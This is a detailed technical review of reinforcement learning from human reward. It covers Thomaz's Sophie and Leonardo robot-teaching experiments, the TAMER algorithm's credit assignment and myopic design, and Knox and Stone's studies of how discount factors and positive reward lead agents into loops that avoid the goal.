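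Guidance reduced the number of actions by 39 percent in Thomaz's own sessions and by 55 percent in the ordinary players', so "theoretical best case", her term for her sessions, does not describe them well. She knew what the experiment was meant to show, and followed a strict routine of rewarding every action and guiding at every opportunity. Presumably her rewards were already so consistent that guidance had less left to improve. Her sessions show that guidance can work when the teacher is skilled, but only the players' results show that ordinary people can use it after a few lines of instruction. The players' results are more useful, because there was never much doubt that telling a robot which object to use would help.

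The players' results have weaknesses. The groups were small, and Thomaz does not mention random assignment for this experiment, although she describes it for her later web experiments. The thesis also gives the average number of actions without guidance as 816.44, but 17 whole numbers cannot have that average, so either the average or the group size must be slightly wrong.

Her use of one-tailed tests matters less here. A one-tailed test checks for a difference only in the direction the researcher predicted, which halves the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance. The p-values for guidance all stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 even when doubled.

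### Showing the trainer where the robot is unsure

A trainer who can give advice still has to know when the robot needs it. Thomaz therefore had Sophie look at objects before acting. The robot looks for one second at the object involved in each action whose Q-value is at or near the highest, so it acts quickly when one action is clearly the best and takes longer when several look equally good. As training goes on, it hesitates less.

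Thomaz tested this on the web with a smaller task that left out the bowl and the spoon. The robot only had to put eggs and flour in the tray and the tray in the oven, which took people 5 to 15 minutes to teach. She randomly assigned players to versions of the game with or without the looking behaviour, and all players could give both reward and guidance. The analysis covers 53 people.

She called the robot's uncertainty low when it had three or fewer equally good actions, and high when it had three or more. (Exactly three counts as both, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.) When the robot looked at its options, players gave a larger share of their guidance at moments when the robot could use it. The share given at high uncertainty rose from 36 to 48 percent, and the share given at low uncertainty fell from 85 to 79 percent.

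Thomaz concludes that people read the robot's gaze and matched their teaching to its needs. But the robot also waited longer when it had more options to look at, while in the other version the pause was always the same length. Players may have given more guidance at uncertain moments because they had more time to. A version in which the robot paused for just as long while staring straight ahead would have separated the two explanations. The one-tailed tests also matter more here, because without the assumption about direction, the p-value for the rise at uncertain moments is 0.054, just above the usual threshold. The experiment measured when people gave guidance, so it does not show that the robot learned faster.

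### Treating punishment as a request to undo

The last change to Sophie addressed the suspicion that punishment had no effect. Thomaz argues that praise means the last action was good, while punishment means it was bad and often also that the robot is now in a situation it should get out of.

In the modified program, a reward below −0.25 lowers the value of the last action as usual, and then the robot reverses that action if it can. It turns back, puts down what it picked up, or picks up what it put down. It cannot undo using one object on another, such as when eggs have been mixed into batter.

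This gives the trainer an immediate response and also helps the robot learn. In ordinary Q-learning, the lower value doesn't affect the robot's choices until it returns to the state where it made the mistake. Undoing the action usually takes the robot straight back to that state, where the lower value makes it likely to try something else. Undoing an action can also prevent disasters. If the robot turns towards the oven with the eggs in its hand and the trainer objects, it turns away again before it can put them in.

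Ninety-seven people played the short web version, either with the undo response or without it. Neither group had the guidance channel.

| | Ordinary response | Undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Failures before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.9 | 40% |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Different states visited | 48 | 42 | 13% |
| Total actions | 256 | 224 | 12% |

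The fall in failures is the best-supported result of the Sophie experiments. It comes from the largest group of players, Thomaz assigned them at random, and the p-values are below 0.001. The evidence that undo shortens training overall is much weaker. Total actions varied so much between players that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095, even with a one-tailed test).

The experiment revealed less about why trainers prefer praise. Thomaz and colleagues predicted that undo might bring positive and negative reward closer to balance, but the thesis reports only how well the robot learned. MacQuarrie writes that undo helped people feel that the robot was no longer ignoring their negative rewards, which fits the second explanation, but also gives no figures.

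Undo also relies on the punishment being about the last action. If a trainer reacts after the robot has taken another action, the robot will reverse that action, which may have been good. Sophie's animated actions were slow enough to make this fairly unlikely, but a faster agent would need a way to work out which action the trainer meant.

### What happened on a physical robot

Thomaz tested the guidance channel, Sophie's gaze and the undo response with trainers only in simulation, on versions of one baking task in which every action had a predictable result. Reducing failures would matter more on a real robot, which might not survive 19 disasters before its first success. But real robots also drop and misperceive objects, and these experiments don't show how well the methods would cope with such errors.

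The same thesis also describes work on a physical robot, Leonardo, a humanoid with 65 independently controlled movements. It saw people and objects through cameras and recognised a limited set of spoken phrases. Unlike Sophie, Leonardo did not learn from a stream of numerical rewards. In one of its learning systems, a teacher explained a task, such as switching on a set of buttons, by asking for one action at a time. The robot compared the buttons before and after, formed several hypotheses about the goal, and used the most likely one when the teacher next asked for the task. If the teacher said "good", that hypothesis gained support. If the teacher said "not quite", the robot waited for the teacher to lead it through the missing steps, then treated the corrected attempt as another example.

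*Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, draws on work with a robot, Leonardo, and a game character, Sophie. It argues that negative feedback concerns both the past and what the person wants to happen next. After negative feedback, Leonardo continues from where it is, with the teacher's help, while Sophie goes back and tries again. Thomaz suggests that a robot will need to do the former when a teacher is there to lead it and the latter when it is exploring alone, but she does not test how it should choose between them. A second learning system let Leonardo explore alone and reverse an action after negative feedback, but the training session that she analyses in detail took place in a virtual playroom.

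The controlled experiment on the physical Leonardo was about its body language. Twenty-one people had to teach it the names of three coloured buttons and then get it to switch them all on. Thomaz analysed 18 of the sessions. For nine people, the robot followed their pointing with its eyes, looked at them when they spoke and shrugged when it hadn't understood. For the other nine, it looked straight ahead except just before pressing or pointing at a button, and nodded or shook its head only when asked a direct question.

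People took 105 seconds on average with the expressive robot and 176 with the other version, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). They did check the expressive robot's knowledge much less often, asking it to point to a button 1.4 times on average instead of 6.9. If its eyes went to the red button when they had meant the blue one, they noticed at once and could correct the mistake.

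This fits the idea behind Sophie's gaze, that people teach better when they can see what a robot is attending to, although these teachers used speech and gesture rather than reward. The most striking difference was in sessions with at least two errors, which took 112 seconds with the expressive robot and 293 seconds when the robot was not expressive. Thomaz reports this difference as highly significant, but the averages imply that it compares six people with four.

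## TAMER: predicting the trainer's reward from delayed signals

Cobot and Sophie linked each human signal to the agent's latest action, which is acceptable only when the agent acts slowly. Knox and Stone designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to learn in fast tasks as well.

A TAMER agent learns to predict how much reward the trainer would give for each action, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Cobot and Sophie instead chose actions to accumulate human reward over time.

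### The three modules

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal divide TAMER into three modules. The credit assigner estimates which recent actions a signal was about. The supervised learner uses those actions as labelled examples to train a reward model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts the human reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The action selector then picks the available action with the highest predicted reward.

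In the first implementations the reward model was linear. A list of numbers $f(s,a)$, the features, describes each pair of state and action, and the prediction is the weighted sum $w \cdot f(s,a)$. The whole agent fits in a short loop:

```
w ← 0
at every time step:
    h ← sum of the trainer's signals since the last step
    if h ≠ 0:
        F ← sum of c × f over recent steps   (c = a step's share of the credit)
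        w ← w + α (h − w·F) F
    s ← current state
    a ← the action with the highest w·f(s,a)
    store f(s,a) and take action a
```

The update line takes a small step, scaled by $\alpha$, to reduce the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(h - w \cdot F)^2$. Suppose one action gets all the credit, its only feature has the value 1, and the model predicts a reward of 0.4. The trainer presses the positive-reward key once, so $h = 1$ and the error is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the prediction rises to 0.52. This calculation doesn't use the next state, whereas Q-learning would add the discounted value of the best action there to the reward.

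With small steps and short training sessions, the predictions may never get close to the rewards the trainer gives. Knox and Stone point out that this does no harm as long as the model ranks the actions in each state correctly, because the agent uses the predictions only to choose between actions.

They also found that the agent usually didn't need random exploration. If it keeps choosing a bad action, a good trainer keeps punishing it until that action's predicted reward falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails if the best action is one the trainer hasn't thought of.

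The model has to predict reward for actions, not just for states. When Knox and colleagues tried a model of states alone, the agent learned little or nothing. This did not surprise them, because the trainer would have had to convey a correct ranking of all the states, which is far harder than showing which of a few actions is best in each state. The agent would also have needed to know which state each action leads to.

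### Dividing a signal among recent actions

When a signal arrives, the agent knows the time but not what the trainer was reacting to. TAMER therefore starts from a probability density $p(x)$, a curve that shows how likely each delay $x$ is. If step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the area under the curve between those times:

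$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

The share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, so the shares add up to 1.

Take a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0.15 to 0.40 seconds, and an agent that acts every 0.1 seconds. The range is 0.25 seconds long, so each step's share is the time for which it overlaps the range, divided by 0.25. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps get these shares:

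| Step, most recent first | Seconds before the signal | Overlap with the range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

TAMER gives the latest action no credit for a reward signal, because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet.

Knox and colleagues based the shape of the curve on a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, which measured how long people took to search a display and press a button. Few answers came very quickly, most came soon after, and the rest formed a long tail. A gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28 roughly fits this pattern. In their first experiments, Knox and Stone also ruled out delays shorter than 0.2 seconds. In practice, they often used a flat range like the one above.

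The calculation assumes that each signal is about a single action. Knox and Stone concede that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, but expect it to do little damage because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps.

There are two ways to turn the shares into training examples. The loop above blends the features of recent steps in proportion to their shares and trains the model to predict the whole signal from the blend. The later version, which Knox and Stone used with Kermitbot, makes each step a separate example. A step's label is the sum of its shares of all the signals, and the step goes to the learner once it is too old to receive any more. After one press worth +1, the four steps in the table would have labels of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the trainer pressed three times in quick succession, the labels would be about three times as large.

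The two versions make identical first corrections if all the predictions start at 0 and the steps share no features. After that, if the same sequence kept earning one press, the blended version would raise its predictions until their weighted sum reached 1, while the separate version's predictions would stop at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. This difference in scale matters less for choosing actions than whether the right action has the highest prediction.

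Kermitbot's steps lasted about 0.8 seconds, so dividing the credit mattered less. With a delay range of 0.15 to 0.40 seconds, any press more than 0.4 seconds into a step counted entirely towards that step. A press 0.3 seconds in was split, with 60 percent going to the current step and 40 percent to the one before.

### Why TAMER does not add up future reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a game may be due to a move made long before, and value functions are used largely to link the two. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already accounts for such delayed effects. The trainer looks at an action, considers where it will lead and then presses a key, so the signal reflects a judgement of the action's long-term consequences. Zhang and colleagues describe the signal as roughly an action value, meaning the value of taking this action and then following the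 policy the trainer has in mind as ideal.

If that is right, adding up predicted rewards over future steps counts the same consequences repeatedly. Kermitbot's trainer approves of a step because it leads towards the water, and approves of the next step for the same reason. TAMER avoids this repetition by using a discount factor of 0. This also makes learning much easier, because the agent only has to fit a function to labelled examples, and there are many well-tested methods for doing that.

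The argument depends on trainers judging actions, which someone who rewards only Kermitbot's arrival at the water doesn't do. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) describes how a TAMER agent ends up with a bad policy when feedback is plain immediate reward, because it maximises that reward greedily. Knox and colleagues called their account of trainers a conjecture and offered the success in Tetris as support. That success shows that people can train an agent this way, but not what they meant by each press. Knox and Stone later tested the choice of discount factor directly, using VI-TAMER, an algorithm that can take future reward into account.

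TAMER's second assumption is that human reward depends only on the state and the action. A given move in a given situation should then earn the same reward whether the agent has been playing well or badly. Knox and Stone doubted this from the beginning. They expected trainers' standards to rise, so they recommended learning methods that could follow a changing target. Such methods can cope with slow drift in the rewards, but they don't represent its cause. The COACH paper later reported evidence that trainers' feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour.

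### Silence and old feedback

In the original algorithm, Knox and Stone skip the update when the trainer gives no signal, because silence may not be a judgement. In the Kermitbot experiments, they instead updated the model at every step, so a move without any reward became an example with the label 0.

Each choice suits a different trainer. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for the best move in some cell and 0.3 for the second best, and the trainer is satisfied and stops pressing keys. If the agent updates at every step with a step size of 0.2, each silent visit reduces the first prediction by a fifth. After five visits it is 0.26, and the agent switches to the worse move. An agent that ignores silence would keep choosing the best move. But suppose the trainer accidentally praises a bad move and, to be encouraging, never punishes anything. The agent that ignores silence may repeat the mistake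 indefinitely, while the other agent's prediction for that move fades.

Instructions can partly settle what a trainer's silence means. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which telling trainers how the agent would interpret silence changed what they meant by it. The interface can also help. When Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to a physical robot called Nexi, the trainer's remote control had a button that switched learning off, so a satisfied trainer could stop giving feedback without the silence being recorded as zero reward.

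Old feedback loses influence because the model learns step by step. With a step size of 0.2, and ignoring overlap with other examples, the latest signal for a given action makes up 20 percent of the prediction, while one from ten updates earlier makes up about 2 percent. The agent can therefore follow a trainer who changes the task or becomes stricter, but a few careless presses can undo a lot of good training. Nexi's reward model instead averaged the most similar past examples, however old they were, and used more of them as training went on, so that no single mistake had much effect.

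### Tetris and mountain car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. In Tetris, an action was the final placement of a falling piece, and the agent placed less than one piece a second, which gave trainers time to judge each placement before the next. In mountain car, a car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so this task needed the credit assigner, which treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

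Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained cars. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. The researchers told the trainers that good performance meant clearing many lines or climbing quickly, but told them nothing about the features or the algorithm. The agents never received the task reward.

The Tetris trainers practised on two agents first, and the results come from their third. By its third game, this agent cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared it with published results for agents that learned from the game's score:

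| Method | Average lines at game 3 | Best average | Games to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| CE+RL | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER has an enormous advantage over the first few games because a person's judgement gets the agent to a decent level almost at once. That judgement then limits the agent, and its final performance is thousands of times lower than that of the best programs. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

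The table simplifies the results. A variant of RRL-KBR that its designers had rejected reached about 42 lines by its third game, but by the fifth it had forgotten what it had learned. Knox and Stone write that policy iteration started from hand-set weights that cleared about 30 lines a game, which does not match the zero in their table. Tetris scores also vary widely. One TAMER agent cleared 809 lines in a single game, which alone would add about 90 to an average over nine trainers.

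The comparison on mountain car was fairer, because Knox and Stone ran both methods themselves with the same features. They compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, which learned from a task reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over 3 episodes and another to do well over 20. Each person trained three cars for 20 episodes each, with the first as practice.

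On average, TAMER agents beat the version tuned for 3 episodes throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five, and after that the two were about equal. The five best trainers' cars outperformed both tuned versions, while the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

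These results support the claim that human reward can save an agent a lot of trial and error early on. However, the episode counts leave out the trainers' practice and the at least 50 rounds of tuning that the Sarsa(λ) agents went through. Knox and Stone also didn't run the car without the credit assigner, so the results don't show how much it contributed to TAMER's success.

*DQN-TAMER* (2018) tested the effect of delay more directly, using simulated feedback in a maze. An agent that simply added the feedback to its task reward learned better than one without feedback when the signals were immediate, but not when they were delayed.

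### When trainers are slower than the estimate

TAMER most needs a good estimate of the delay when the agent acts quickly. In the example with steps of 0.1 seconds, if the trainer takes 0.55 seconds to react, the whole signal goes to actions that came after the one the trainer meant. This does little harm if the agent was doing the same thing throughout, as a car accelerating up a slope often is, but if the agent has changed its action, the new action gets the blame for the old one. Kermitbot's steps were long, so a signal with the same delay would usually still have been credited to the right move.

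Knox and colleagues suggested measuring each trainer's reactions in a visual search test beforehand and adjusting the curve to fit, but researchers have tended to use one estimate for everyone. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applied the gamma distribution from the first TAMER papers to spoken feedback, although that distribution came from a study of people pressing buttons.

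Even a curve fitted to one person may not stay accurate. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied a related method in which a person takes control when a simulated vehicle goes wrong. People sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the vehicle would recover. The researchers expect such delays to grow as the agent improves and people come to trust it, so they ask the person afterwards roughly how late each intervention was. A TAMER trainer presses a reward key instead of taking control, but can be distracted or patient in the same way, and a fixed curve based on reaction times would account for neither.

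Some signals come before the action they are about. A dog owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake is objecting to what the dog is about to do. Knox and colleagues expected trainers to treat agents the same way, as many of Sophie's trainers had with the empty bowl. TAMER can credit signals only to past actions, so it would apply the "No!" to the staring.

Training can also go wrong when the trainer and the agent have different information about what is happening. The robot Nexi had to learn how to move in relation to an object that the trainer carried, and such mismatches caused nearly all the failed sessions. Nexi started moving some time after choosing a new action, so the trainer's signals could reach the wrong one. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, which gave the trainer time to see it. The most common cause of failure was the object leaving the range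 of the tracking cameras. Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position, while the trainer judged the robot by the real one. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved this problem.

### What the features leave out

A reward model can learn only the distinctions that its features express. If Kermitbot's only feature were the straight-line distance to the water, two cells on opposite sides of a wall could have identical feature values. The trainer might praise moving up in one and punish it in the other, and the model would then predict a reward near 0 for both. More feedback would not help, and the robot would seem to the trainer to keep forgetting what it had been taught.

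The first TAMER agents therefore learned quickly partly because their designers had chosen suitable features. In Tetris, the features described how a placement changed the board, so feedback on one bad placement could change the predicted reward for many similar ones. Nexi needed only two features, the distance and the angle to the object. A short list of suitable features is much harder to write for an agent that sees through a camera, and Deep TAMER later used a neural network to learn from images.

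### The work left to the trainer

Like any fully myopic agent, a TAMER agent needs a trainer who will micromanage it. Its reward model stores what to do but not why. If someone put a new wall across Kermitbot's route, the trainer would have to teach it a detour, because the robot would have learned which way to go from each cell but not that the goal was to reach the water.

For simple behaviour this can still be quick. Knox trained Nexi to do five things, such as keeping a conversational distance from the object or turning away from it, by changing only the rewards. Four of them took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes of active training each. The first, going up to the object, took 27.3 minutes, but Knox had less practice then and the alarm was not yet in place. Knox had also designed the algorithm and was the only person who trained the robot in this study.

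Less expert trainers have had mixed results. In a later Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone report that eight of 27 trainers produced agents that cleared fewer than ten lines a game, with many averaging less than one. All eight trainers gave more positive than negative reward, but the researchers don't say whether they judged placements badly, gave feedback too rarely or gave up early.

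## Discounting, positive reward and loops that avoid the goal

TAMER ignores future reward because its designers believed that trainers already take an action's consequences into account. Knox and Stone tested that choice in their *Framing* study (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2015), the source of the Kermitbot task. Across six experiments, they varied how far ahead the agent looked, whether the task ended at the goal, and how well the agent maximised its learning objective. They checked whether the agent did what its trainer wanted.

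### How far ahead earlier agents looked

When a program supplies the reward, researchers rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that the values are generally lower in systems that learn from people. They collected the values for these systems, in some cases by writing to the designers. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie used 0.75, TAMER used 0, and three other systems used 0.75 or 0.9.

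The one apparent exception was a prosthetic arm controller that used a discount factor of 0.99. But the arm acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. Kermitbot's steps last 0.8 seconds, so it would need a discount factor of about 0.2 to discount as steeply per second.

The same conversion makes Cobot look much less short-sighted. Its actions were about three and a half minutes apart, so a reward seven minutes ahead still kept about half its value. But the number of decisions between an action and a reward also matters, and Cobot discounted steeply per decision.

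MacGlashan and colleagues mention the arm and Cobot as cases where maximising human reward had some success. Neither had a goal that ended the task, and Knox and Stone's experiments suggest this was important.

### Why a loop can be worth more than the goal

The pacing Kermitbot repeats a loop that never reaches the water. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit* if its rewards add up to more than zero.

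Pacing earned the robot an average of 0.5 per step, compared with 1 per step on the 19-step route to the water. If every step of the loop pays that average, its discounted return is

$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

The route's return, if the episode ends at the water, is

$$1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{18} = \frac{1-\gamma^{19}}{1-\gamma}$$

The table shows how the comparison changes with the discount factor.

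| | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, 0.5 per step forever | 1.7 | 50 | infinite |
| Route, 1 per step for 19 steps, then the end | 3.3 | 17.4 | 19 |
| Same route, repeated because the task continues | 3.3 | 100 | infinite |

In the episodic task, the route is worth more than the loop at a discount factor γ of 0.7, but the loop is worth more at 0.99. They are worth the same when γ¹⁹ = 0.5, so γ is about 0.96.

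A trainer could try to fix this with a larger reward at the water. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for the last step would have to be about 39 higher, so the trainer would have to press the reward key 39 more times within 0.8 seconds. With a discount factor of 1, no finite reward is enough, because the loop's return is infinite.

If the task continues after the goal, reaching the water no longer cuts off the agent's supply of reward. The robot goes back to the start and can earn another 19 points, so at 0.99 the route is worth 100 and beats the loop again. (With a discount factor of 1, both sums are infinite and the agent cannot compare them, so researchers generally avoid that value in continuing tasks.)

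The end of the episode matters whenever a trainer adds the same amount of encouragement, $c$, to every reward. In a continuing task, this raises the return of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, a policy that takes longer to finish collects $c$ more times. If every step originally earned −1, the agent should finish as soon as possible. If the trainer adds 1.5 to each reward, every step earns 0.5, and an agent that doesn't discount should never finish.

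Real trainers do tend to favour positive reward. Most of Sophie's trainers did, and in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone found the same in their own earlier experiments. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Researchers who add hand-written bonuses to a task reward had already encountered positive circuits, but Knox and Stone were the first to connect them with the way people reward agents.

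Making every signal negative, for example by subtracting a constant, would always give the agent an incentive to finish. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every way of ending the task is a good one. A car that loses a point for every second on the road could score highest by crashing immediately. The designer would have to know in advance which endings were goals, and the trainer could no longer decide that.

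### The same rewards with different discount factors

The first experiment used the reward models that 19 people had produced when they trained TAMER on mountain car. Knox and Stone froze each model and used it to supply the reward for a new learner, which practised for 4,000 episodes. They did this with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, and stopped any episode that reached 400 steps.

With a discount factor of 1, final performance was the worst possible for all 19 models, because the car never reached the top within the limit. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet for every model, the learner collected more predicted human reward per episode with a discount factor of 1 than with 0. Knox and Stone watched the cars for five of the models, and each car repeated roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds. Many had driven well early in training and got worse as they learned to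 collect more reward.

Each model stayed fixed while only the discount factor changed, so the result is strong evidence that far-sightedness caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about live training, because the 19 people had taught myopic agents, and someone who saw a car going in circles might have started punishing it.

### VI-TAMER and the episodic grid

To test trainers who could respond, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which first appeared under that name in Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. It keeps TAMER's credit assigner and reward model but chooses actions differently. VI stands for value iteration, a standard method for working out how much each state is worth when the agent knows where every action leads. The agent repeatedly goes through all the states and replaces each value with

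$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\hat{H}(s,a)$ is the predicted human reward and $s'$ is the cell the action leads to. Kermitbot has a map of the grid, so it can do this without moving. It then takes the action with the highest value in brackets.

Suppose the trainer presses the reward key five times when the robot reaches the water, and the model has learned to predict 5 for that last move and 0 for every other move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next sweeps make the cell before it worth 4.95, the one before that about 4.90, and so on back to the start, which is worth about 4.2. Those five presses can therefore teach the whole route, whereas a myopic agent would learn only the last move from them.

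VI-TAMER updates all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds, about 40 times per step, which keeps the agent's behaviour close to optimal for its current reward model. If the agent fails, the likely cause is therefore the learning objective combined with the trainer's rewards, rather than a poor search for the best policy.

Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and promised 25 percent more pay to those whose robots ranked in the top half. They randomly assigned each trainer to one of five discount factors. After they removed incomplete records and people who gave hardly any feedback, 42 trainers remained, with seven to ten in each group. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps, which took four minutes.

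Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Robots with a discount factor of 0 were much more likely to reach the water all five times than those at 1 (p = 0.0006), and somewhat more likely than those at 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

In each group, every trainer whose robot never reached the water had a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than every trainer whose robot did reach it. The highest ratio at which anyone succeeded also fell as the discount factor rose. These results fit the idea that praise was keeping the robots away from the water. If people had simply praised good robots and punished bad ones, the trainers of successful robots would have had the higher ratios.

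Trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor. Everyone with a fully myopic robot gave more positive than negative reward, but at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more negative. One person whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that it hardly reacted to the reward key and that only punishment worked. These changes were rarely enough to remove every positive circuit, and 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one at the end of training. About half of the trainers who had mostly punished their robots still left one, because praise has to outweigh punishment in only a small part of the grid for a circuit to form.

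All 35 of those models would make an agent avoid the water at a discount factor of 1, even though some came from successful training with a myopic robot.

### Letting the task continue

Knox and Stone then repeated the experiment as a continuing task. The only change to the calculation was that VI-TAMER now treated reaching the water as a move back to the first cell, and so counted all the future reward that could follow. The task looked the same to the trainer, because the robot had always returned to the start after reaching the water.

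This time 107 trainers remained after filtering, with 20 to 23 per group. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within the limit, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Results did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1. The link between praise and failure also disappeared. At discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful robots now received a higher proportion of positive reward, as one would expect.

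Knox and Stone describe their result with a discount factor of 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. They don't count the prosthetic arm because its time steps were so short.

The two versions ran at different times and may have attracted different people. A fully myopic robot behaves identically in both, yet its success rate was lower, though not significantly, in the continuing experiment. Comparing exact success rates across the experiments is therefore risky. The difference between the versions at high discount factors was much larger, and a later experiment that randomly assigned trainers to both versions confirmed it.

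A drawback of making a task continuing is that the trainer has to reward some actions more than others. Rewarding every step with −1 encourages the agent to finish an episodic task quickly, but in the continuing version every policy earns the same −1 per step, so the agent has no reason to go to the water.

### Learning the goal as well as the route

Knox and Stone argue that a far-sighted agent is useful even if myopic robots did just as well, because it can learn what the trainer is trying to achieve. They ran two tests on the robots that had reached the water five times in the continuing experiment.

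The first test started each robot from each of ten cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. Robots trained with higher discount factors reached the water from more of these cells. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached it from all ten. Knox and Stone point out that the discount factor may also have affected how much of the grid each robot explored during training, so some of the advantage could have come from having already visited the test cells.

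In the second test, an obstacle blocked the shortest route two cells before the water. The researchers set the predicted reward to 0 for the two moves that used to lead into that cell, since the trainer had never judged what would now happen there. The robot had 100 steps to find another way round.

| Discount factor | Robots that found the water with the route blocked |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | none |
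| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

The results at 0.99 are encouraging, particularly since nobody had taught the robots a detour. But ten of the 19 still failed, even though all of them had learned the original task and nearly all had passed the first test. The way they were rewarded may be one reason. A trainer who gives +1 for each move along the intended route and −1 for any other move teaches only the route, whatever the discount factor. Several trainers described strategies like this. A high discount factor lets a trainer communicate a goal only if the trainer rewards the robot for reaching it.

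VI-TAMER could use the map to work out the consequences of moves it had never tried, so the results don't show that a robot without a map would find its way from unfamiliar cells.

### When the agent updates mainly nearby states

Updating the values of all 30 cells is easy, but most interesting tasks have far too many states for this. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms, including Q-learning, spend most of their updates on states that the agent visits or could soon reach. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this with a version called aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates the values along them. It favours sequences that look promising but also tries those it has rarely tried.

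All the robots in this experiment had a discount factor of 0.99. In the continuing task, robots that updated mainly nearby cells took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for robots that updated the whole grid. The robots that updated mainly nearby cells were also far less likely to reach it ten times (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward caused this. All values start at 0. Suppose the trainer gives an average reward of 0.3 per step near the robot's starting position. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the cells it visits there gradually approach 30, while a distant cell that the planner has never updated stays at 0. The robot therefore turns back towards those cells. It never gets near the water, so the trainer cannot reward it there.

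Full sweeps avoid most of this difference. An unvisited cell next to a familiar one is worth at least 0.99 × 30, or 29.7, because the robot could step back. A little punishment in the familiar area is then enough to make the robot try somewhere new. The researchers' maps of the learned values fit this explanation. With local updates, cells far from the robot's experience often kept their initial value of 0.

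Making the task continue no longer gave a clear advantage either, as robots with local updates did about equally well in the episodic and continuing versions. Good behaviour may have lasted longer in the continuing version. Of the robots that took a shortest route during their first five trips, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version and 7 of 9 in the episodic one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

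The frozen mountain-car models gave a somewhat better result. Here the learner also concentrated its updates on states it visited, and continuing the task improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At 0.99, the car saved an average of 153 steps per episode. But performance was still poor above 0.9. The best discount factor was 0.7, which beat full myopia by only about eight steps, not a significant difference. These models came from complete trips to the goal with a myopic agent, so the learner already had predictions of reward near the top of the hill.

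A possible remedy is to start all the values high, so that unknown states look attractive. But the agent would then explore a lot and seem to ignore its trainer. Knox and Stone expected this to frustrate people, and suggested but did not test starting from an estimate of the average reward instead.

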